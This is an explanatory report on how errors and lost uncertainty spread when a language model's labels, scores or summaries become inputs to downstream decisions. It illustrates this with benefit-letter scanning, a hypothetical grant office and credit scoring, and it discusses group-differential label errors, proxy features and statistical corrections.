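# Harms that emerge when one model's outputs become another system's inputs

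## How one model's output becomes another system's input

A language model is a program that learns patterns from large amounts of text and uses them to process or write text. Most people know these models as chatbots, but organisations also use them in administrative systems to sort incoming letters, mark messages that may need an urgent reply, or shorten long documents. Other software or an official then acts on the result. In *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister Norris (2026) said that one such tool, which summarises asylum interviews for UK decision-makers, went into operation in April 2026.

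An upstream model is one whose output goes to another system. The downstream system uses that output to make a decision or produce a further output, and it can be a second model, a fixed rule or a human official. The upstream model and everything that acts on its output, up to the final decision, form a pipeline. Each step in the pipeline is a stage. An interface is the point where one stage passes its output to the next, and the term also covers what is passed. Training a new model on an older model's outputs is a different process, which this report does not cover.

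Some harms in a pipeline occur because one model does its job badly, and testing that model would reveal the problem. Pipeline harms are harder to catch because they arise from how the stages fit together. Component evaluations, which test one model by itself against its own metric, do not show them. Neumann and Singh describe a hypothetical case in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*. An employee tells a company's mental-health chatbot that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and an outside classification service returns the verdict "crisis". A language model writes a therapeutic reply to match, and the employee's moment of stress leads to a formal report on file. The classifier may have been wrong, but its verdict may well have depended on what the database added, which a test of the classifier on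 single messages would not include.

### A pipeline, step by step

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays state benefits, scans about 25,000 letters a day that are not on its own forms. DWP's *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner*, a public record from November 2025, describes the process. Software converts each scanned page, including handwriting, into text, and a further step removes personal details. A language model then checks the text for signs that the writer is vulnerable, under eight themes such as financial hardship or self-harm. The reference numbers of letters with such signs go on a daily list for an analytics team. The remaining letters go to a second classifier, which labels each with one of nine subjects, such as "change of address". Staff receive the list and the labels. DWP states that neither tool influences who is entitled to a benefit.

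Even this simple system has several stages, and each stage after the first uses the output of an earlier one. If the handwriting software misread "evicted" as "invited", the vulnerability check would have no access to the original word.

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) uses the control theory term "series interconnection" for any arrangement in which one system's output is the next one's input. As the paper describes it, an automated decision usually starts with a model that takes in features, the variables *x* that describe a case, and computes a prediction *ŷ* = *f*(*x*). A decision rule then compares the prediction with a threshold *ȳ* and sets the decision *d* to 1 (review the case, say) if *ŷ* ≥ *ȳ*, and to 0 otherwise.

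In a pipeline, one of the entries in *x* can be a prediction. Alongside income and household size, *x* may include *m*(*t*), the label that an upstream model *m* gave to a text *t*. The function *f* handles *m*(*t*) like any other entry, without distinguishing a measured fact from another model's prediction.

The practice is older than today's language models. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) described how engineers at Google found it convenient to take features from other systems, and warned of "undeclared consumers", which silently use a model's output as their own input. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (2021) discusses an image-captioning system that chained three models, the last of which ranked candidate captions. That ranker received both the original picture and the candidate captions, so it could compare the earlier models'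 work with the picture, unlike a scoring rule that receives only a yes or a no.

Language models have widened the range of material that can enter such a chain, because they turn free text into data that a program can use. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*, a guide for developers, explains how to make a model's answer follow a fixed format, so that the receiving program finds, for example, a field named "urgent" that contains either yes or no. This guarantees that no fields are missing and no values fall outside the permitted list, but the model can still answer "yes" when the correct answer is "no".

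### What labels, scores and texts leave out

When a model's output passes to another system, that system may not receive information about the output's source, the model's uncertainty about it, or the purpose its makers intended. How much is lost depends largely on whether the output is a label, a number or text.

A label puts a case in one of a few categories. A risk flag is a yes-or-no label that marks a person or case for suspicion, concern or extra checks. Labels lose the most information about a model's uncertainty. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that must pick one of three search queries. In one situation it gives them probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02; in another, 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. Both times the interface passes on only the first query, so the downstream system can't tell a near-certain choice from a near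 three-way tie. The same would hold if the options were "negative", "neutral" and "positive". Shi and colleagues use the term "confidence laundering" for cases where an uncertain choice takes on a valid-looking form and whatever receives it relies on it too much.

Systems often produce a flag by applying a threshold to a number. DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages*, a record from October 2025, describes a tool that searches benefit claimants' online messages for particular words and phrases, weights them, and computes the probability that a message is urgent. The tool uses logistic regression, a simple statistical method, rather than a language model. If the probability is above a set threshold, caseworkers see a red flag on the message. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, they would see the same flag on messages scored 0.51 and 0.99, and no flag on messages scored 0.49 and 0.01. In medical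 statistics, *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)* warns that dividing a continuous measurement into categories discards information, and that the loss is greatest with only two categories.

A numerical score avoids that loss but still compresses every reason for doubt into one figure, so a 0.6 might reflect a vague letter, a bad scan or two conflicting statements. A bare number also doesn't indicate what it measures. Sculley and colleagues listed this among the warning signs of a badly built system, and argued that a prediction should come with information about which model produced it and how to use it.

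Purpose matters most with scores, because they are easily reused. *Causal Post-Processing of Predictive Models* (2024) distinguishes predicting an outcome from estimating what an intervention would change. A score that ranks tenants by their risk of falling behind on rent does not rank them by how much a grant would help, since the tenant at highest risk may lose the home with or without one. The predictive score can still be a workable substitute if it tracks the actual goal closely enough. The required quality also depends on the use. Xia, Zhu and colleagues point out in *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (2026) that ranking cases for attention mainly needs a useful order, whereas automatic control needs a stable threshold, so a signal can be good enough for ranking but inadequate for control. The people who apply a score may also work for a different organisation from the one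 that computed it. German banks, for example, use the SCHUFA credit score, the subject of the EU Court of Justice's press release *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023).

Text seems the richest of the three because a summary has room for reasons and hedges, but a summary doesn't show what it omits. Five lines drawn from a three-page letter look the same whether they leave out a greeting or the one fact the decision depends on. Hedges can also disappear. "I think they cut my hours in May, the payslip isn't clear" can become "Applicant's hours fell in May", which loses the applicant's doubt, and the model's own doubt about the passage may never have been included. The instruction that produced the summary usually isn't passed on either, so a reader may not know that someone asked for the financial facts only. In United Nations University's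 *The Invisible Handshake*, Tshilidzi Marwala argues that text progressively loses uncertainty, context and origin as people pass it from one language model to another. The essay reasons from ordinary use and offers no measurements, so it is better read as a hypothesis about text pipelines than as evidence of how much they lose.

Any of the three kinds can reach the next system without a record of where it came from. *Decision Provenance* (2018) argued that accountability depends on recording the origin and lineage of data, models and decisions as they move between systems. This is difficult partly because, as Neumann and Singh observe, each party in a chain can generally see and control only the components it manages itself.

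Xia and colleagues think that human oversight at a later stage cannot restore an uncertainty signal lost between two technical components. This seems right when later stages can learn about the case only through the interface. DWP's daily list, however, includes a reference to the scanned letter, which staff can open. Doing so takes time that the model was supposed to save, and it shows staff what the letter says but not how close the model's decision was.

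Shi and colleagues tested this in a small experiment. A language model with about 1.5 billion parameters, small by current standards, searched the web and answered each of a set of questions 20 times. If the answers differed widely in meaning, the researchers counted the model as uncertain on that question. They then tried to predict that uncertainty from four kinds of output: the answer alone, the answer with a confidence score, the answer with a written statement of doubt, and the answer with data from the model's internal state. The internal data worked best. Scores and written statements were more informative than the answer alone, but less so than the internal data. Trivia-style questions are quite different from benefit claims, but the result suggests that the choice of interface affects how much information about a model's uncertainty reaches the next system, and that attaching a confidence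 score only partly prevents the loss.

### An invented example: the grant office

A hardship-grant office, which does not exist, receives 10,000 letters from people asking for help with rent, heating or food. A language model processes every letter and produces three outputs:

- a sentiment label, such as "negative" or "neutral"
- a flag, yes or no, for "possible misstatement"
- a five-line summary.

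A scoring rule uses the flag as a feature when choosing cases for review. A caseworker reads the summary. The sentiment label goes into the case file, where other systems could pick it up later.

The language model is the upstream model, and the rule and the caseworker are downstream systems with different interfaces to it. The rule receives only a yes or no for each letter. It does not receive the sentence that triggered the flag, any indication of how confident the model was, or a definition of "misstatement", which might cover a lie, a wrong date or a clumsy translation. The caseworker receives more information, but only what fits in five lines.

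Sensitivity and the false-positive rate describe how well a flag like this one works. Consider a hypothetical test on 1,000 letters, separate from the office's 10,000, where the testers already know that 100 letters contain a misstatement and 900 do not. Sensitivity is the share of cases with the trait that the model correctly flags. If it flags 80 of the 100 letters with a misstatement, its sensitivity is 80 ÷ 100 = 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of cases without the trait that the model wrongly flags. If it flags 45 of the 900 letters without a misstatement, the rate is 45 ÷ 900 = 5%.

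Neither figure gives the chance that a particular flag is right, which also depends on how common the trait is. DWP's urgent-message tool had a sensitivity of 79.7% in 2024, yet only 15.3% of the messages it flagged were urgent, which DWP regards as normal for a rare outcome. The sensitivity figure is also uncertain, because staff labelling the training data flagged only messages with particular keywords, and urgent messages without them may have counted as non-urgent. DWP caseworkers read every message anyway, so a false flag there mostly means that someone gets a faster reply than they needed, whereas at the grant office it can put an honest applicant under review.

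## Labels and risk flags as features: how errors reach the decision

The grant office's flag for possible misstatements is a measurement, so it can be wrong. Epidemiologists have worked on this problem for decades because they often depend on imperfect yes-or-no records of who smoked or who breathed in a particular dust. They look mainly at whether the errors are correlated with other variables. *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies*, from the European Food Safety Authority, calls misclassification non-differential when sick and healthy people are equally likely to have a wrong exposure record, and differential when they are not. In a pipeline, error rates may differ between groups as well as between outcomes. For example, a flag may be wrong more often for people who write in a second language.

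### The simplest case

Suppose 8,000 of the office's 10,000 letters come from applicants in group A and 2,000 from applicants in group B, who might be the second-language writers. In both groups, 5% of letters contain a misstatement, and the flag catches 90% of those. Its false-positive rate is 5% in group A and 10% in group B.

| | Group A | Group B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
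| Letters with a misstatement | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Correct flags | 360 | 90 | 450 |
| Missed misstatements | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| False flags | 380 | 190 | 570 |

Group B makes up a fifth of the applicants but gets a third of the false flags. The flag is wrong on 620 letters (570 false flags and 50 misses), which makes it 93.8% accurate, compared with 95% for a program that never flagged anyone.

Two other figures matter more here. The positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged letters that contain a misstatement, is 450 ÷ 1,020, or 44.1%. The negative predictive value (NPV), the share of unflagged letters that contain no misstatement, is 8,930 ÷ 8,980, or 99.4%.

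Now suppose an analyst wants to know how strongly misstatements go with some outcome, such as the amount the office overpays. Let *μ*₁ be the average outcome for letters with a misstatement and *μ*₀ the average for letters without. The analyst sees only flags, and each flagged or unflagged pile is a mixture:

- average among flagged letters = PPV × *μ*₁ + (1 − PPV) × *μ*₀
- average among unflagged letters = (1 − NPV) × *μ*₁ + NPV × *μ*₀

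Subtracting the second line from the first gives

measured difference = (PPV + NPV − 1) × (*μ*₁ − *μ*₀).

Suppose the office overpays people whose letters contain a misstatement by £500 on average and everyone else by £100, a true difference of £400. The factor is 0.441 + 0.994 − 1 = 0.435, so the analyst finds a difference of £174. The derivation assumes that the flag is unrelated to the overpayment both among letters that contain a misstatement and among letters that don't. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), which examines labels made by language models, credits a 1973 paper by the economist Aigner with the finding that mislabelling a yes-or-no feature shrinks its estimated effect.

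Shrinkage can protect a downstream system. If the office trains its scoring model on past flags, the model learns the £174 effect, which is correctly discounted for a flag that is wrong more often than not. But the model applies the same discount to everyone, although 49% of flags are right in group A and only 32% in group B. The average overpayment behind a flag is therefore about £295 in group A and £229 in group B, and a model that predicts £276 for both overstates it for group B by £48. An official who sets the flag's weight by hand may not discount it at all.

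### When errors do more than shrink an effect

The formula changes if the label is the outcome of an analysis rather than a feature. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on drug discovery, derives that the measured difference between two groups' shares equals the true difference times (sensitivity + specificity − 1), where specificity is one minus the false-positive rate. False flags add the same amount to both groups' shares, so they cancel in the subtraction. They don't cancel at the grant office, where misstatements occur in 5% of letters in each group but the flag marks 9.25% of group A and 14% of group B. An analyst who compared the flagged shares would report a gap of almost five points that does not exist, and collecting more letters would increase the analyst's confidence in it without correcting the error.

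Label errors can also be correlated with the outcome. In the LinkedIn data that *Who Is the Regression About?* analyses, the labelling model was more likely to miss people with the trait if they were better paid, and these misses account for all of the bias. The paper concludes that checking precision (PPV) alone is not enough. Analysts need to know the label's sensitivity in each subgroup and which people the model misses.

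Cooper, Powers and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and pitfalls in analyzing, reporting, and interpreting health effects*, list cases where even non-differential errors may not simply shrink an estimate. In one, a single questionnaire supplies both the exposure and the outcome, so their errors depend on each other. The equivalent in a pipeline would be one language model that reads a letter and produces both the flag and the label the office later uses to judge the flag. In another, a feature has several categories, and the estimate for any one of them can move either way. They also describe how a coarse label can reverse the direction of an estimate. In research on silica dust and lupus, standard job codes gave a relative risk of 0.4, as if the dust protected workers, while detailed job histories gave 2.9.

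### From wrong labels to changed decisions

The number of people whose decision changes depends on the decision rule, so none of these formulas gives it. Suppose the grant office gives every applicant a base score, spread evenly from 0 to 99 and unrelated to the flag or its errors, and reviews anyone whose total score reaches 80. If a flag adds 15 points, it changes the decision only for applicants with a base score from 65 to 79, who are 15% of applicants, so the 620 label errors change about 93 decisions. If a flag triggers review by itself, it changes the decision for everyone with a base score below 80, who are 80% of applicants, so the same errors change about 496 decisions.

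| Effect of the label errors | Flag adds 15 points | Flag triggers review |
|---|---|---|
| Extra reviews, group A | 57 | 304 |
| Extra reviews, group B | 28.5 | 152 |
| Reviews that should have happened | 7.5 | 40 |
| Decisions changed | 93 | 496 |

Both columns use the same model, with the same accuracy and false-positive rates, so testing the flag on its own could not reveal any difference between the two offices. An honest applicant in group B has a 1.5% chance of a review caused by a false flag in the milder office and an 8% chance in the other. These figures assume that scores are evenly spread. If many applicants scored just below 80, the 15-point version would change far more decisions. The same arithmetic applies when a lender turns an applicant's text into a feature for a credit score.

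### Do labels really differ by group?

The gap between false-positive rates of 5% and 10% is hypothetical, but recent tests have found labels that vary with dialect, gender and the people a text is about.

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested sentiment labels. The researchers had a language model translate 17,479 tweets from African American English into Standard American English and back. Six other models labelled the versions positive, negative or neutral. To separate dialect from bad translation, the researchers looked at posts where a model gave the original and the back-translated version the same label, and where native speakers had judged the back-translation natural. The standard version still got a different label for 13% to 48% of these posts, depending on the model. The two models with the highest rates also often changed their label between the two African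 American English versions, so some of their disagreement may come from inconsistent labelling. The test doesn't establish which version got the more negative label, or which label was right, and an office would need to know both to predict who gets hurt.

The direction of errors is clearer in medicine. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) gave five models descriptions of emergency patients and asked for an urgency level from 1 to 5. Swapping the patient's gender and first name changed the level in 9.9% to 43.8% of pairs. Two models more often gave the woman the less urgent level, one of them by a ratio of about two to one. Two were close to even, and one gave the man the less urgent level slightly more often. The model with the two-to-one ratio still showed no problem on a common group check, which compares how well the urgency levels match actual hospital admissions for women and for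 men. For one model, removing name, age and gender from the description cut the rate of changed levels from 11.7% to 0.5%, about the same as when the same question is repeated.

Current models can also have high overall accuracy and still make more errors for some groups than others. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested four models in September 2026 on hate-speech sentences that were identical except for the group they named. All four had a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) above 0.95, but two missed hateful sentences about women more often than the same sentences about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. In their explanations, the models often described the sentence about women as personal dislike and the same sentence about another group as an attack on that group. Adding a definition of hate speech that listed sex as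 a protected characteristic did not close the gap.

The same study shows that not every raw gap in error rates reflects bias in the model. When Wang and Song compared identical sentences, the differences in false-positive rates mostly disappeared. They had come from reclaimed slurs, which the test set contained for only some groups. The same caution applies to the results in another paper. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) found that Perspective, a service that scores text for toxicity, correctly flagged 87 texts about gay people as hate speech and wrongly flagged 508. Part of that excess may reflect which texts were in the collection, but someone who writes that they are glad to be gay is still wrongly flagged.

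*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) argues that speakers of under-represented dialects and languages face both kinds of error, because moderation systems mistake their ordinary speech for abuse and miss abuse aimed at them. An organisation also cannot assume that a good result on one task will carry over to another. In *HALF*, Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025) scored eight models from 0 to 1, with higher scores for models whose outputs changed or worsened less in response to cues such as gender, ethnicity and age. GPT-4.1 scored 0.65 on one mental-health risk task and 0.10 on another.

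These tests make a gap like the grant office's plausible, but all of them stop at the label.

### What wrong labels do to research findings

Social scientists have the best evidence on what happens one step further on, because they use language models to label texts and then run regressions, which estimate how an outcome varies with one or more features. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated this process at scale with 37 labelling tasks from 21 datasets, such as deciding whether a sentence in a British party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. They had 18 models label the texts, using several prompts for each task, which produced 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, each comparing two sets of texts. One hypothesis might be that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic sentences than Labour ones.

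The researchers ran every regression with human labels and again with each set of model labels. A conclusion counted as wrong if the model's labels produced a statistically significant difference where the human labels showed none, missed one that the human labels showed, or reversed its direction. The best models led to wrong conclusions about 31% of the time and the smallest about half the time. These rates give equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference. GPT-4o, one of the best, produced a false finding for 26% of the hypotheses without a difference. Where there was a difference, it missed it in 32% of cases and reversed it in 4%. Even when it got the conclusion right, the estimated size of the difference was off by about 40% on average.

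Purely random label errors should make real effects harder to detect without creating extra false findings, at least in the simple case that *Effects of Non-Differential Exposure Misclassification on False Conclusions in Hypothesis-Generating Studies* analyses. Baumann and colleagues checked this with labels drawn at random and got false findings for about 8% of hypotheses and misses for 93%. A false-finding rate of 26% is hard to explain unless the models' errors were more common in some sets of texts than in others, the same pattern that gives group B its extra false flags.

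Good labels did not reliably prevent wrong conclusions. In one task, some combinations of model and prompt scored 93% on a standard measure of label quality and still led to wrong conclusions half the time. Egami and Shin (2026) give the mathematical reason in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*. The bias is the average, over all cases, of the label's error multiplied by how much an error in that case moves the regression. Even when accuracy is high, the few errors can fall where they move the regression most.

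Prompt wording mattered little on average. Whether a prompt was detailed or included examples accounted for under 1% of the variation that the researchers could explain. However, they could explain only about 15% of the total, and better prompts may also have had an effect by improving the labels, which their analysis counted separately. Someone who picked freely among the models and prompts could still produce a statistically significant result for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real difference. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) finds that changing the context around an item moved its label about six times as far as adding cues of prestige did, and warns that such errors can exaggerate or reverse a relationship as well as weaken it.

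The 31% figure is rough for several reasons. The researchers measured errors against human labels, after removing texts on which annotators disagreed. Results near the conventional significance threshold flip easily, and error rates there approached 70%, though they were also high further from it. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so today's best would probably do better, but the gains from size were already slowing. Going from 1 billion to 8 billion parameters cut the Llama models' error rate by 14 percentage points, and going from 8 billion to 70 billion cut it by 5.

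### Correcting an analysis with human labels

One remedy is to use only human labels. With just 100 of them, Baumann and colleagues got false findings about 10% of the time, compared with 30% to 40% when they combined human labels with uncorrected model labels. But 100 labels are too few to detect many real differences, and even with 1,000, the overall rate of wrong conclusions, which includes missed differences, was about 20%.

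Another remedy is to use human labels to measure the model's error and then remove it. Prediction-powered inference does this directly. Suppose the grant office wants to know how many of its 10,000 letters contain a misstatement, and staff check 1,000 of them at random. The calculation has three steps:

1. Count the flags on all the letters: 1,020.
2. Compare flags with the truth in the checked letters. On average these contain 57 false flags and 5 missed misstatements, a surplus of 52.
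3. Scale the surplus up to all the letters, which gives 520, and subtract it. The result is 500, the true number.

Design-based supervised learning follows the same logic but first improves the prediction. Egami and Shin set out the procedure for regressions. Staff check a random sample, and the analyst knows each letter's chance *ρ* of selection, here one in ten. The analyst uses the checked letters to train a new predictor of the truth, drawing on the flag and whatever else is on file, and arranges the training so that no letter helps to predict itself. Every letter then contributes to the regression as follows:

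contribution with the predicted label + (*R* ÷ *ρ*) × (contribution with the true label − contribution with the predicted label)

*R* is 1 for a checked letter and 0 for the rest, so each checked letter's correction counts ten times, once for itself and nine times for letters that nobody checked. The result is right on average however bad the model's labels are, because the analyst chooses at random which letters to check.

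An estimate that is right on average can still be off in any one sample, depending on which letters are checked. In the counting example, the simple correction would typically miss the true 500 by about 73. Scaling up the misstatements in the 1,000 checked letters, without using the flag, would typically miss by about 65, so using the flag this way makes the estimate slightly worse. Design-based supervised learning would typically miss by only about 52, because its predictor would treat a flagged letter as 44% likely to contain a misstatement rather than as certain to contain one. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) likewise reports that keeping a model's probabilities, instead of only its top choice, can affect how efficient a corrected analysis is.

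This noise explains the trade-off that Baumann and colleagues found. Design-based supervised learning and a related method greatly reduced false findings, and the related method reached the intended 5% rate with as few as 100 human labels. But their wider margins of error raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points compared with uncorrected mixtures. With 1,000 human labels, using those labels alone best balanced the two kinds of mistake. A researcher announcing a discovery may accept more missed effects in exchange for fewer false findings, but an agency checking whether its flag harms a minority may not, because the harm continues if the check misses it. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) lists some packages that correct labels used as features and others that handle only outcomes, so the choice of software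 also matters.

Some methods from 2026 are designed to correct for error without human labels. *When Predictions Become Regressors* (2026) uses repeated measurements of the same case. Egami and Shin combine at least three imperfect labels, for instance from different language models, and assume that the models' errors are independent given the true label and the observed features of the case. This is a strong assumption. In Wang and Song's test, all four models were wrong on the same sentence 9.5 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. Some of that overlap might disappear after adjusting for features of the text, and Egami and Shin provide checks for it, but an office with no human labels would find it hard to be sure.

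### From averages to individuals

The 31% of regressions that reached a wrong conclusion is not an estimate of how many people would get a wrong decision. If a flag missed 50 misstatements and wrongly marked 50 honest letters, the office's count of misstatements would be correct, but 100 applicants would have the wrong label. A few wrong labels can also change the conclusion of a borderline regression even when almost everyone's label is correct. The regressions do show that a model's errors often vary with the kind of text, and that a high accuracy score is weak evidence against this. Rerunning the rule on a sample, with true labels in place of the flags, would show directly whose review changes.

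Even perfect labels can mislead a model, because past decisions shape the outcomes on record. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) describe how a child-welfare model trained on recorded outcomes can mark a child as low-risk because similar children did well after getting help. At the grant office, a family that kept its home because of a grant would be recorded only as having kept its home. When Zhang and Coston asked language models to write the code for such predictions without guidance in the prompt, the newest models dealt with this problem in 23% of child-welfare answers and 2% of healthcare answers. With full instructions, nearly all answers dealt with it.

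Statistical corrections fix errors in averages, but they can only partly help in individual cases. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes a version that learns the model's expected error for each kind of case and subtracts it from the label. For a flagged applicant in group B, the corrected value would be 0.32 instead of 1, so a rule that adds 15 points when a misstatement is certain would add about 5. This is fairer to group B as a whole, and fewer honest applicants would be reviewed. But honest and dishonest applicants who were flagged would get the same 5 points, and someone would still have to read the letters to tell them apart.

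## Credit: deciding on a score produced by someone else

Staff at the grant office can open a letter when a flag looks wrong, but a bank that buys a credit score from another company often can't check it in a similar way. It receives a number with little information about how the company reached it. Lenders have worked this way for decades, using ordinary statistics. Language models add a new kind of input by turning what an applicant or a loan officer writes into a number. A default model, which estimates the chance that a borrower will fail to repay, then uses that number alongside income and debts.

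### From a loan description to a feature

Sanz-Guerrero and Arroyo (2024), in *Credit Risk Meets Large Language Models*, built such a pipeline with data from Lending Club, a US platform where private investors funded loans to individuals. Borrowers could describe in their own words why they wanted the money. The upstream model was BERT, a language model from 2018 that analyses text but does not write it. The process has five steps:

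1. Collect past loans that have a description and a known outcome.
2. Train BERT further on these descriptions until its output separates loans that defaulted from loans that borrowers repaid.
3. Give the model a new description *t*. It returns a risk score *s* = *g*(*t*) between 0 and 1.
4. Add *s* as a column in the lender's table, next to income, loan amount and the rest.
5. Run a conventional default model on the whole row: *p* = *f*(income, amount, …, *s*). Here *f* was XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees.

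Adding the score improved the loan-default model's balanced accuracy and its AUC, which is the chance that the model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repaid. It also changed how the model used its other inputs, in ways that varied with the loan's purpose. Testing BERT alone could not show this second effect, because it occurs inside the default model.

If the text model was trained on a loan's outcome, its score for that loan partly reflects the memorized outcome. A model trained to predict default from such scores gives them too much weight, because scores for new applicants are less predictive. The usual precaution is to score each training loan with a version of the text model that wasn't trained on that loan.

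Lenders can extract more than a risk score from text. *Unleashing the power of text for credit default prediction* (Wu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) lists several other examples in its review of earlier research. Iyer and colleagues used the percentage of misspelt words in a loan description. Yu and colleagues had ChatGPT infer borrowers' "big five" personality traits, such as conscientiousness, and passed these to a conventional classifier. Stevenson and colleagues used BERT's internal representation of a loan officer's assessment, which is a long list of numbers. Because these numbers have no individual meaning, it is hard for a developer to argue about whether one of them should count, as they could with misspellings.

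Wu and colleagues tested a longer chain on 2,460 small-business loans that a Chinese bank made in 2008 and 2009. For each loan they had 31 conventional variables and an assessment by a loan officer. ChatGPT analysed each assessment and wrote a refined version in a consistent format. The researchers then trained default models with the conventional variables alone, with the officers' texts added, and with ChatGPT's texts added. Both kinds of text improved predictions. ChatGPT's versions did better than the officers' in most comparisons and usually led to higher estimated profits. ChatGPT's analysis of possible delinquency was the most useful part.

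Only 60 of the 2,460 borrowers defaulted, so the size of any gain is uncertain. A test set with a fifth of the loans would contain about 12 defaults, and catching one more would raise sensitivity by eight percentage points. Even if accuracy improves, ChatGPT's thoughts on delinquency may include suspicions that the officer never had, because Wu and colleagues expected it to infer relevant cues as well as tidy the prose. The default model receives these thoughts in the same text as the officer's observations. A borrower who asked the officer about a refusal might be told of a concern that nobody at the bank had raised.

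Other developers remove the hand-off. *LendNova* (2026) describes a language model that assesses risk directly from the raw, jargon-heavy text of credit-bureau records, without hand-built features. Combining language models with established scoring methods is still a common proposal, partly because language models tend to do worse than those methods on tables of numbers. *Interpretable LLMs for Credit Risk* (Golec and AlabdulJalil, 2025) reviews 60 papers from 2020 to 2025. That count reflects research interest and doesn't show how many banks use such systems.

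### When a text feature carries a trait the lender left out

A lender may exclude sex, ethnicity or schooling from its model but still include a proxy, a feature that carries information about an excluded trait. Home address is the familiar example, and German law does not allow a lender to use a score calculated from address data alone. Text contains many less obvious candidates, such as the share of misspelt words, which probably depends on schooling, dyslexia and whether someone is writing in their first language.

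An analyst can test whether a text feature *s* is a proxy for a trait by training two models to predict the trait, one from the permitted variables *X* and the other from *X* and *s*, then comparing them on people neither model has seen. If the second model does better, *s* carries information about the trait that *X* does not. Both models include *X* because income, a permitted variable, also predicts schooling. A feature that predicts schooling only through income gives the default model no new information about schooling.

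Suppose 1,000 applicants have the same income, debts and loan amount. Half are graduates. A language model labels each loan description "polished" or "rough".

| | Graduates | Others | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Polished description | 400 | 150 | 550 |
| Rough description | 100 | 350 | 450 |
| Defaults | 20 | 40 | 60 |

The label is a proxy for schooling. Without it, a guess about who is a graduate is right half the time, because the permitted variables are identical for both groups. With it, guessing "graduate" for every polished description and "non-graduate" for the rest is right for 400 + 350 = 750 people, or 75%.

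Now suppose that writing is unrelated to repayment within either group. Graduates default 4% of the time and the others 8%, perhaps because the others have less secure jobs. The polished pile then contains 16 + 12 = 28 defaults, a rate of 5.1%, and the rough pile contains 4 + 28 = 32, a rate of 7.1%. A default model that isn't given applicants' schooling will therefore assign rough writers a higher risk. If the lender refuses anyone with an estimated risk above 6.5%, it turns down 20% of graduates and 70% of the others. Without the label, everyone would have an estimated risk of 6% and the lender would accept them all.

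A second check is whether the label still predicts default once schooling is known. Here it doesn't, so all of the label's predictive value came from schooling. If rough writers in both groups defaulted 7.1% of the time and polished writers 5.1%, the label would reflect a real difference in risk. The proxy test would still give 75%, and the lender would refuse the same people. Whether the lender should use the label anyway is a legal and moral question that no statistical test will settle.

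The economists Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor proposed a remedy for the first case in 2011. The lender includes the trait when it trains the model, so that other features don't absorb its effect, and then scores every applicant as if they had the average value of the trait. In the example, the model would give writing no weight and score everyone at 6% again.

Both the checks and the remedy need data on the trait, which a lender may not have or may not be free to use. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally prohibits processing data that reveal ethnic origin, with exceptions such as explicit consent. A lender could still run the test on volunteers. It should also test all the text features together, since several weak clues can add up to a strong one.

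### Once applicants use AI to write

The Lending Club descriptions and the Chinese assessments both date from before ChatGPT. Today an applicant can have a language model write the description, which removes misspellings and changes what the text features measure. An early study in Wu and colleagues' review found that borrowers influenced lenders' decisions by calling themselves "trustworthy" or "moral", and a language model can now phrase such claims well with no effort from the borrower. Wu and colleagues also give some indirect evidence that rewriting matters. ChatGPT's versions of the officers' assessments differed clearly from the originals in length, meaning and style, so a model trained to predict default from one kind of text may not work well on the other.

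If everyone used AI equally, a label for polished writing would become useless. Unequal use is worse because it concentrates refusals among non-graduates. Suppose that 80% of the graduates and 40% of the non-graduates among the 450 rough writers start using AI to polish their descriptions, with no change in who repays. Only 20 graduates and 210 non-graduates still have a rough description. The lender refuses fewer people, but 91% of those it refuses are now non-graduates, up from 78%. It refuses 4% of all graduates and 42% of all non-graduates.

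The lender might not notice, because the label would still appear to work in a routine check against repayment records. Rough writers now default 7.7% of the time and polished writers 5.5%, a slightly wider gap than before. These figures rest on made-up rates of AI use, and real applicants may behave differently. But they suggest that a lender should repeat the proxy test as writing habits change, even if the model predicts default as accurately as ever.

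### Asking a language model for the decision

Some researchers skip the default-prediction model and ask a language model directly whether to approve a loan. *Accept or Deny?* (Azime, Kanubala and colleagues, 2025) tests ten models on loan records from Ghana, Germany and the United States. A language model needs each table row as text, so the study tries several formats, including a list of fields ("sex: female, loan duration: 48 months") and an ordinary sentence about a 32-year-old woman who wants a loan for education.

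With the plain list of fields and no solved examples, none of the ten models beat simple logistic regression. The sentence-like formats often gave better predictions but also larger gaps between men and women. Adding a few solved examples to the prompt raised performance by 5% to 60%, but the effect on fairness varied by country. The applicant's circumstances were the same in every format, so these differences came from the prompt.

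The models had between 7 and 70 billion parameters and are now well behind the best, so their accuracy is weak evidence about current systems. The fairness gaps are also noisy because the researchers tested on a fifth of each dataset, which for Ghana means about 123 people, most of them men. Other studies have been more favourable. Wu and colleagues cite one in which ChatGPT, with carefully designed prompts, outperformed traditional methods while using much less training data.

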